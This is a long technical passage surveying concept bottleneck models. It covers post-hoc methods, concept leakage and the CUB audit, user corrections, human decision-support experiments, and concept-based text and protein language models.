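A few hundred expert labels recover most of the concept quality that machine labels lose, and on skin lesions they do about as well as full supervision. On all four data sets, the task scores with CLIP are either better than the fully labeled bottleneck's or within 0.01 of them.

The method's task score on birds is 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the fully labeled bottleneck. The quality of the pretrained features probably explains much of this advantage, because replacing CLIP with the image model DINOv3 raised the score to 0.88. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that fewer labels are better. A prediction-only classifier on the same features might do better still, but the paper doesn't report one.

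### Adding concepts to a trained network

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced, need fewer labels because they learn only a direction for each concept in a trained network's features. The researchers used 50 images with each concept and 50 without it, so the 112 bird attributes required 11,200 labels. An ordinary joint bottleneck on the same frozen network needed about 20 times as many to reach similar accuracy, equivalent to labeling every attribute in 2,000 photographs.

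The extra labels improved accuracy somewhat. With every training photograph labeled, the joint bottleneck reached 62.9%, 4.1 points above the post-hoc bottleneck and 1.7 points above the original network.

The images used to learn the concepts can come from a different data set. For skin cancer, Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned eight concepts, such as irregular streaks, from one collection of images and applied them to two others. On the collection used to train the original network, the AUROC fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On the other, it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, a substantial loss, although the paper describes both results as matching the original network. Adding the residual raised the second score to 0.801.

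The residual also makes the model harder to correct. In one case, every training photograph of a table contained a dog, but the test photographs did not. The researchers deleted the "dog" concept from the rule for tables and rescaled the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual and 5.8 points with it, because the residual could still detect the deleted concept.

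Newer post-hoc methods such as *Concepts from Representations* (2026) need no labeled examples because they extract concepts from the trained network's features and use multimodal models to describe them.

### Making a trained network respond to corrections

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, left out the bottleneck and edited the network's internal activations instead. Their method needs concept labels only for a small validation set. First, a probe learns to predict the concepts from the activations z at one layer. When a doctor supplies corrected concepts c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimize

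λ · (probe's error on c′) + distance between z and z′

The remaining layers then compute a new prediction from z′. Suppose the layer has two activations, and the probe detects fluid in the lungs from the second one alone. Correcting "fluid" changes only the second activation, so the remaining layers still receive any other information the first one carries.

Such edits may not affect a network's prediction if its later layers don't use the directions the probe found. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the later layers to predict the correct label from edited activations. The earlier layers stayed fixed, which kept the probe valid.

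The test used chest x-rays from a Boston hospital. The task was to decide whether an x-ray showed any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 specific labels taken from radiologists' reports. The table gives the AUROC before any corrections.

| Model | Chest x-rays | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.789 | 0.996 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 0.765 | 0.988 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.801 | 0.996 |
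| Original network fine-tuned for corrections | 0.808 | 0.996 |

On the chest x-rays, fine-tuning improved on the original network, while the joint bottleneck did worse. Fine-tuning used the validation set as extra training data, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same data scored 0.773 and 0.785, both below the original.

Corrections had no useful effect on the original x-ray network, but after fine-tuning, they improved its predictions more than the joint bottleneck's. In a separate test on artificial data, corrections still helped when the researchers cut the validation set to 0.5% of its original size. Corrections to the post-hoc bottleneck helped slightly on the x-rays but otherwise did nothing or made the predictions worse.

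The fine-tuned network is still not a bottleneck, because its uncorrected predictions can depend on anything in the activations.

### When starting from a trained network limits the loss

A trained network already has features that work for the task, and neither post-hoc method changes them. In Laguna and colleagues' method, the later layers still receive all of these features. In a post-hoc bottleneck, the label predictor receives only the part of the features that the concept directions cover. If a network's score for melanoma is e₁ + e₂ and the only concept measures e₁, no label predictor can recover an e₂ that is independent of e₁. This is why 170 concepts were too few for CIFAR-100, where the bottleneck lost 18 points of accuracy. The features there have 1,024 dimensions, and 170 directions cover at most 170 of them.

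Freezing the features also prevents the network from learning the concepts better. A network trained only on diagnoses can lose findings that don't help predict them. On the artificial data in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, a probe on the original network predicted the concepts with an AUROC of 0.716, while a bottleneck trained on concept labels from the start reached 0.837. The two models were about equally accurate at the task. A hospital that needs both findings and diagnoses to be reliable may therefore have to label more images and retrain the network, even if a post-hoc method would preserve its diagnostic accuracy.

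## Is the explanation still genuine when accuracy is preserved?

An accurate concept model often explains its predictions only in part. Its score for "red wing" may carry information about other attributes or the species, and the model may detect belly color from the bird's head. In an October 2026 audit of models trained on the CUB bird photographs, the accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43% when each score was based on a small patch of the image. Researchers disagree about how much of this extra information to remove, since a model with too few concepts needs some of it to be accurate. In experiments with people, concepts gave an overall advantage over a prediction alone on only one of two tasks, and only among participants who corrected the concepts.

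### What a concept score can carry

A concept label for "red wing" is 0 or 1, but a network's score can be any number in between. Suppose a data set contains cardinals, summer tanagers, blue jays and crows, and only the first two have red wings. The network gives every cardinal a score of 0.97, every tanager 0.83 and every other bird 0.05. All these scores round to the correct label, but the unrounded scores also distinguish cardinals from tanagers, which the label cannot do.

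This extra information is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga describes two kinds using the mutual information I(A; B), the number of bits of information that A provides about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the network's representation of it, and Y the task label.

- *Task leakage* means that the representation reveals more about the label than the true concept does: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).
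- *Inter-concept leakage* means that it reveals more about another concept j than the true concept does: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the example, the true value of "red wing" halves the list of possible species, so it provides 1 bit about the species. The score provides 1.5 bits because it also identifies the species of every red-winged bird. The score also leaks information about crests. Cardinals and blue jays have crests, so knowing only whether a bird has red wings provides no information about its crest, but the score provides half a bit.

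Skirzyński and colleagues computed both kinds of average for four designs, each trained once on the same artificial images. A concept embedding model leaked about twice as much as an ordinary bottleneck on both measures. An energy-based model called ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. Low leakage therefore does not prove that a model's predictions depend on its concepts.

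### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues with one radiological finding at a time. They compared each version with a predictor that received the true value of the same finding. The table gives the error in arthritis grades, with the range over the ten findings in the first column.

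| Model | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well with one finding as with ten, and much better than the true value of that finding allowed. Its single unit must therefore have carried a good deal of information about the grade beyond the finding. The test probably exaggerates the problem in the full model, because Margeloiu and colleagues removed nine of the ten concept losses but kept the loss weight at 1, which cut the total weight of concept supervision to a tenth.

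Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training. The maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. They caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

They blamed the leakage on joint training, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it without joint training. They trained a network to detect fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's scores for four and five. The true values of both concepts were "no" for every image, so they allowed at most 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69% using the scores.

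The score for "four" varies with an image's distance from the network's boundary between "four" and "not four". Different digits lie at different distances, so their scores differ even when they all round to "no". Sequential training prevents the task loss from influencing the concepts, but the label predictor can still use these differences.

A missing concept makes leakage worse under joint training. In another test, the label was whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A predictor given the true values of those two concepts can reach an AUROC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

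Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a free unit for the missing concept, hoping that each named unit would then encode only its own concept. The free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named ones. Training the representations to be uncorrelated also failed, since two uncorrelated quantities can still reveal a lot about each other. Even yes-or-no values could carry unintended information. A modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than the researchers had expected.

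### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Saralajew and colleagues start their 2026 audit with the roughly 82% agreement between CUB's class-level labels and the annotations of individual photographs. Keeping only the annotations marked as certain raised agreement to just 84%, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. This can happen when only one sex of a species has the attribute and most of the photographs show the other sex.

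A network that reported exactly what the annotators saw in each photograph would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. The ordinary bottleneck in the audit scores about 95%. To score that high, it has to predict attributes typical of a species even when the photograph doesn't show them, so a near-perfect concept score on CUB is a reason for suspicion.

The annotations also contain too little information to explain the task accuracy of published concept models, which often exceeds 70%. Saralajew and colleagues reached 37.5% accuracy from the annotated attributes of each photograph. They caution that this is not a strict upper bound, because the annotators made mistakes and an image network may detect degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The researchers instead treat 37.5% as the center of a range, and accuracy based on genuine concept scores should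 fall near that range.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers froze each trained model and trained a linear probe to predict the species from the model's concept scores. If the probe correctly identifies fewer birds than the model, the model may be using information outside the scores. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to yes or no.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy (%) | Probe on scores (%) | Probe on rounded scores (%) |
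|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embeddings | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Instance-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embeddings | Instance-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

For the embedding model, the probe falls 7 points short with class-level labels and 15 points short with instance-level labels. A probe on the full concept vectors closes most or all of this difference, so the missing information is in the vectors, where a user who reads only the scores cannot see it. The ordinary bottleneck has no such vectors, and its smaller shortfall may be partly due to fitting the probe after training.

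Rounding the scores to yes-or-no values before passing them to the label predictor is a common defense against leakage, but it removes very little on the usual version of CUB. The labels there are class-level, so each species' combination of yes-or-no answers still identifies it.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

A concept score can also carry species information because the network computes it from the whole photograph. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on 224-pixel-wide images with BagNet, an image network whose features each depend on one small square of the image. They gave each concept its own features and measured species accuracy with a probe. They trained only on concept labels, except in the last row, where they added the task loss.

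| Part of the image behind each score | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it (ResNet50) | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Using 33-pixel patches instead of the whole image lowers species accuracy by 29 points, to near the 37.5% obtained from the true attributes. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from context beyond a local patch.

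Part of the drop occurs because some concept scores lose legitimate evidence along with the leaked information, since a small patch can't contain a whole wing pattern or body shape. Concept accuracy therefore falls too, and with 9-pixel patches it is below the roughly 80% that comes from always answering "absent". Changing the backbone may also have changed more than the patch size, and the researchers don't present the 29 points as an exact measure of leakage.

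The first and last BagNet rows give a cleaner comparison, since both use 33-pixel patches. Adding the task loss raised species accuracy by 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by 20. With the task loss, the concept scores evidently depend more on features that separate species and less on the attributes they are named after.

### Do the scores depend on the right part of the bird?

Because the patches are small, the researchers could check where each score comes from. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, so they measured how often a score's strongest patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part the attribute describes. They included only cases where the attribute was present, the part was visible and the model had detected the attribute.

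| Body part | Class-level labels (%) | Instance-level labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

When trained on class-level labels, the network predicted many wing, body and tail attributes from the head. The head is a good indicator of the species, and the species determines every class-level label, so training does not push the network to use the wing when predicting wing attributes. Training on labels for each photograph reduced this reliance on the head, but the network still rarely located tails and legs.

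The occlusion test works for any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the photograph that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the model with 33-pixel patches, where scores range from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.44 on average, 0.36 more than when they blurred a random region. In the concept embedding model, where scores range from 0 to 1, it fell by only 0.03, barely more than for a random region. Yet the same blurring changed that model's predicted species in 19% of cases.

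A user of the embedding model could therefore cover a bird's belly and see the predicted species change while the belly scores stay almost the same. The two models' score drops are not directly comparable because the models use different backbones and crop the photographs differently, but the embedding model's near-zero drop is informative even without the comparison.

The patch model also passed only partly. Blurring the head lowered scores for head attributes by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered their scores by only 0.14. The researchers did not test user corrections, but the results suggest why these might go wrong. If a label predictor has learned to treat the "belly" score as evidence from the head, a user who changes the score after examining the belly gives the predictor a value that means something different from what it learned.

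### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concepts are incomplete. It is then more useful to ask whether the leaked information interferes with the concepts.

The proposed answer is *benign leakage*. Its definition divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ that doesn't. Leakage is benign if two conditions approximately hold:

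- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the label that the image X provides beyond the true concepts.
- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i stands for all concepts except i. Once the rest of the bottleneck is known, the part that a correction changes tells as much about the label as the true concept would, given the other true concepts.

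The score for "red wing" in the first example fails the sufficiency condition if no other concept in the list separates the two red species. Correcting the score from 0.83 to 1 overwrites the whole representation, so nothing is left that could encode the difference between tanagers and cardinals. A model with free units or concept vectors could still encode it after the correction.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training loss:

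task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × task loss with all concepts corrected

The last term is the kind of intervention loss that Marcou and colleagues used with their free units. Computing it means running the label predictor a second time with every concept set to its true value. In a concept embedding model, this added about 10% to the training time.

A short proof links the new term to sufficiency. With cross-entropy loss and a label predictor flexible enough to output the true probabilities, the lowest achievable value of the term is

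H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The network can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the term only by raising I(Y; R | C), the information the remainders add. But the proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept's own part of the representation, so it does not establish localization.

For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. Reading a concept from the place where corrections put it should be simpler than storing it again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this idea, 22 units of an ordinary network with no concept loss were assigned to bird attributes and set to the true values in the added term. The network became responsive to corrections, and its own values for those units came to match the attributes with an AUROC of 81%.

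### How a leaky model compares with a strict one

In the experiment with only 22 bird attributes, the model with 500 free units and the added loss reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. It predicted the attributes about as well as the bottleneck did, with an AUROC of 93.7% compared with 93.9%, and correcting its attribute predictions raised its accuracy further.

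Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the label predictors' weights. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights were noted in each model. The leaky model trained with the added loss had 4.3 of these in common with the strict model on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the added loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the strict one. By this measure, the added loss makes the leaky model use the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model, which has only those concepts to use.

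The list of top weights can understate how much a model relies on its free units, because a free unit can take very large values and decide a prediction even with a small weight. The two models predict the attributes about equally well, but one identifies the bird correctly 26 percentage points more often. The free units probably account for most of that difference, and their contribution doesn't appear in the list.

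The added loss was not enough on its own for SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. Espinosa Zarlenga also randomly switched off 75% of the free units during training to keep the models from memorizing the training images. Leakage harmed corrections because the concept lists were incomplete. With all 112 bird attributes, every leaky design tested gained from corrections even without the added loss, though some gained very little.

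### Where the two papers agree

Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign and don't treat every gain in accuracy as a defect, but they insist that researchers find out where additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can harm corrections and that a model that leaks offers only a partial explanation. Neither paper supports judging a concept model by task accuracy and concept accuracy alone.

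Espinosa Zarlenga treats the 112 attributes of the CUB data set as complete, because each species has its own class-level profile. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete, because the attributes visible in a photograph often don't identify the species. Both are right about the labels they have in mind. The class-level profiles are enough to identify the species, but they don't fully describe what a photograph shows.

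The definition of benign leakage also leaves out the audit's main concern, which is whether a concept's score comes from the right part of the image. Its two conditions refer only to the information in a representation, so a model could satisfy both while predicting every belly attribute from the head. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. A doctor who checks a finding against the x-ray still needs the score to come from the right place, even if the problem is a general one.

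### The accuracy cost of reducing leakage

Removing leakage reduces accuracy more when the task relies on it more. Debot and Marra's 2025 penalty on side-channel use reduced accuracy by only 0.19 points on celebrity faces, though cutting off the side channel completely might have reduced it further.

Stricter measures in the CUB audit reduced accuracy far more. Using small patches lowered it by 29 points, and Saralajew and colleagues also tested restricting how a concept score is computed. In a standard bottleneck, this score is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the concept's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept. The two lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in scores, and long feature vectors tended to activate many concepts at once.

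Fixing both lengths removed this effect and reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The researchers conclude that the lengths carry species information. Part of the drop may simply be because scores limited to between −1 and 1 make it hard for a label predictor to separate 200 species.

### Correcting concepts in artificial tasks

If leakage damages corrections, the effect should be visible on benchmarks where researchers know exactly which concepts determine the label. Skirzyński and colleagues built two such benchmarks. No people took part; the corrections came from the true concept values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, or a large language model that examined the image.

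The first benchmark contains 7,680 cartoon robots, each labeled a "Glorp" or a "Drent" depending on features such as head and foot shape. The training images included only six of the ten foot types. The researchers trained an ordinary bottleneck on three sets of concepts. The first set contained the concepts in the true rule. The second listed the six foot types separately, as annotators who had seen only the training images might do. The third used the same list as the second, with labels from CLIP. A prediction-only network reached 88% accuracy.

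| Concepts | Before corrections (%) | True values (%) | Simulated expert (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| From the training images | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Same list, labels from CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |

The last three columns show accuracy after correcting every concept for the robots where a correction seemed likely to change the answer. With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the bottleneck is 4 points more accurate than the prediction-only network. With the annotators' list, it is still about 2 points less accurate. Four in ten test robots have a foot type that is missing from the list, so no correction can supply it. The other designs, including concept embeddings, could in principle have found the foot shape in the image, but none was more accurate than the prediction-only network with this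 list.

With CLIP's labels, correcting the model's answers to their true values lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 15 points. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's scores with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the answers, yet accuracy still fell by 11 points. The label predictor had been relying on the exact scores, and any correction erased the information they leaked.

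The same thing happened on real photographs. On 25 bird species, correcting every attribute raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a label-free bottleneck from 84.8% to 44.5%. These results come from a single training run, but the contrast is large. A user choosing by accuracy alone would pick the label-free model, then make it less accurate by correcting its concepts. On skin lesions, correcting all seven of the clinicians' concepts raised the supervised model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, while the label-free version lost about a percentage point.

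The simulated expert's corrections also helped more than the language model's, although each source was right about 80% of the time. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, which was the concept the bottleneck detected worst and where corrections were most needed. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the language model's corrections became the more helpful ones. An assistant that fails on the same concepts as the network is of little use for correcting it, even if its average accuracy is high.

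### When concepts save work

The second benchmark tests automation. A model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid and passes uncertain boards to a person. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains all nine digits, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided themselves.

The ordinary bottleneck decided 80% of the boards without help, and the prediction-only network decided 3%. Verifying up to three concepts on each uncertain board raised the bottleneck's share to 84%. These concepts are complete by construction, which is rare in practice. The bottleneck also had an advantage beyond the concept labels, because its concept detectors used the output of a separately trained digit recognizer, while the prediction-only network learned end to end from images and labels.

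When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the image resolution, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. The bottleneck alone then determined the decision for only 59% of the boards. They expect similar behavior in document checks that require many conditions to hold at once, though they warn that absolute results on real data may be worse.

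### Do concepts help people make decisions?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 705 participants after exclusions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar task with vague concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar sparrows, Le Conte's and Savannah, which were unfamiliar but had concepts that were easy to see, such as "striped chest".

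Each participant judged ten items with one of four kinds of support: none, the model's predicted label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that the participant could switch on and off. In the last case, the model updated its prediction after every change. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

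| Support | Emails (%) | Sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. On sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the label alone. The model by itself would have scored 80% on both tasks, so people working with concepts did only slightly better than if they had accepted every prediction.

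Concepts did help some people notice the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Participants who could adjust the concepts were more likely to change those the model had wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%.

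About a third of the participants who could adjust concepts never did so. Leaving them out raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone, but produced no significant advantage on emails. People who choose to use a feature may simply be more motivated, so the sparrow result is weaker evidence than a comparison of the full groups. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation should have produced a similar benefit on emails. That is a fair point, although motivation may help less on a familiar task.

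The comparison with unaided participants has a weakness on the sparrow task. The researchers excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and the failures were concentrated in the unaided group. They then assigned the last 151 recruits non-randomly to even out the group sizes. The results did not change when they analyzed only the first 400 recruits, who had been assigned at random.

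Adjusting concepts may also have made people more skeptical. On both tasks, participants who made changes agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than the label-only group did. This was one of eight questions about trust, and the overall trust scores did not differ significantly. Each additional concept error seemed to make participants who saw the sparrow concepts but couldn't change them less likely to follow a correct prediction, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

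The experiment avoided the grounding problem that the CUB audit found. Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and they checked the concept labels by hand because the standard labels might have confused participants. In ordinary use, people would also see photographs of birds from behind, with a score for a striped chest that isn't visible.

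The label-only group received predictions from the same bottleneck model with its concepts hidden. This isolates the effect of showing concepts, but doesn't test whether people would do even better with a more accurate network that offers no explanation. The model was 80% accurate on the chosen items, so people had many mistakes to catch. Concepts may help less when a model is nearly always right.

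## Does the result hold in language models?

The result largely holds for text classification. On four data sets, a RoBERTa network that had to classify texts through concepts stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the same network without concepts, though its concept labels were partly derived from the correct answers. The evidence for open-ended generation is weaker. Every generator described below keeps some units without labels, and its developers either measured quality indirectly or compared the full-size model with models trained on different data. None of the main results separates the share of the output that passes through named concepts from the rest.

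### Classifying text

A text classifier, like a bird classifier, chooses from a short list of answers, so the full bottleneck works for text with few changes. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), an early example, gave concepts more than two values. For example, the concept "food" in a restaurant review could be positive, negative or unknown.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built larger classifiers without human concept labels, using a method similar to the label-free image bottleneck. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a sentence embedding model scores how similar each training text is to each concept. They then correct the scores by setting to zero any that are negative or that belong to a concept listed for a class other than the text's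 own. The language model and a concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concepts alone.

They tested the method on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). The baseline was the same RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on the class labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gap to the baseline in parentheses.

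| Data set | Concepts | No concepts | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 208 | 94.62 | 90.12 (4.50) | 94.07 (0.55) |
| Yelp | 248 | 97.78 | 93.12 (4.66) | 98.06 (−0.28) |
| AG News | 216 | 95.08 | 90.09 (4.99) | 94.53 (0.55) |
| DBpedia | 476 | 99.17 | 98.31 (0.86) | 99.28 (−0.11) |

The gaps were also small with other language models. The largest was 1.85 points with GPT-2 and 0.67 with Gemma2-2B. The Gemma2 bottleneck even beat its baseline by 2.3 points on Yelp, but that baseline was probably poorly tuned, since it was less accurate than the much smaller RoBERTa.

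The correction step makes these results look better than they are. Each concept belongs to one class, so after the correction a text has nonzero scores only for concepts of its own class. A network that reproduces the scores has therefore already learned to classify the text, much as class-level bird labels identify the species. The correction also makes some labels wrong. If a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the price, its score for "amazing flavors" becomes zero.

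Without the correction, the gap is 4.5 to 5 points on three of the four data sets. This uncorrected gap better indicates what happens when the concept labels depend only on the text, although errors by the embedding model probably account for some of it.

The classifiers use their concepts. When Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of them as complaining about prices. Crowdworkers rated how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a model trained on labels that Llama 3 generated for only 1,000 texts per data set.

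Newer designs such as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) put concept layers at several depths of the network instead of just one near the output.

### Why generation needs units without labels

A text generator predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 of them. If it predicted each token using only the four AG News topics as concepts, it would give the same probabilities for the next token at every point in every sports article, whatever words came before, so it could not write a sentence.

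*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text. For n tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log loss in bits. So if a list of concepts lacks one bit of information about each token, the lowest perplexity a full bottleneck can reach doubles.

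A longer list of concepts helps, but topics and tone do not determine grammar or exact wording. The generators below are therefore all partial bottlenecks.

### Fine-tuning a generator with concepts

Sun and colleagues also converted the pretrained models Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B into concept-based generators. They used the class labels of the same four data sets as concepts, so each model had between 2 and 14 concepts. They limited each of the three larger data sets to 100,000 texts. A linear layer predicts the next token from both the concept units and a parallel layer of free units.

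Sun and colleagues added a small classifier to keep the free units from encoding the topic. During training, the classifier is optimized to predict the concept from these units, while the units are optimized to make its predictions uniform. The total loss includes the terms for these two objectives, the usual concept and token losses, and a penalty on the concept weights.

To test whether the concept units could control the generated text, the researchers set one unit to 100 and the others to zero, and a separate classifier judged whether the text had the intended topic or sentiment. With Llama3-8B, 76% to 95% of the texts did, depending on the data set, compared with 21% to 69% without the contest.

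The next table compares the perplexity of text from each ordinary fine-tuned model with that of text from its concept-based version. Lower is better.

| Base model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 84.7 → 116.2 | 6.6 → 13.0 | 12.5 → 18.3 | 41.5 → 37.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.3 → 78.9 | 11.6 → 17.1 | 23.0 → 30.6 | 29.0 → 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 → 55.3 | 8.9 → 14.8 | 21.8 → 23.2 | 25.2 → 14.9 |

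Perplexity is higher with concepts in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues call the results similar because text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. That is a reasonable argument about fluency, but several of the differences are large, such as on Yelp, where the perplexity of the Llama3-8B text doubles.

These perplexity figures measure how predictable each model's freely generated text was to the original Llama3-8B. Dull or repetitive text can therefore score better than good but unusual text. The comparison is fair in that the base models and fine-tuning data match, but it doesn't measure how much worse the concept-based models predict real text, as the usual kind of perplexity would.

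### Protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained such models from scratch, with 24 million to 3 billion parameters, on sequences from the public databases UniRef50 and SWISS-PROT.

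Of the models' 718 concepts, 704 are database annotations, such as a protein's function or the organism it comes from. Software calculates the other 14, including molecular weight and electric charge, from the sequence. The training loss combines errors on the hidden amino acids, errors on the concepts, and a penalty on overlap between the concept representation and the unsupervised one.

The concepts, like news topics, describe the whole sequence rather than single positions, so the model also needs the unsupervised part. Ismail and colleagues consider such a part unavoidable for generation and acknowledge that it can still contain some information about the concepts.

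The table shows perplexity on 10,000 antibody sequences. The vocabulary has 33 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would result in a perplexity of 33. LBSTER and ESM2 are ordinary protein language models. The two models in the middle rows receive the true concept values as part of their input.

| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
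| ESM2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Concepts as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Concepts as input, also predicted | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

The bottleneck predicts antibodies better than ESM2 at all three sizes they share. It also beats LBSTER at 24 million parameters but not at 150 million. The paper concludes that performance does not drop significantly, but it doesn't say that LBSTER and ESM2 learned from the same sequences. At 150 million parameters, the two ordinary models differ from each other by more than either differs from the bottleneck, so factors other than concepts also affect performance.

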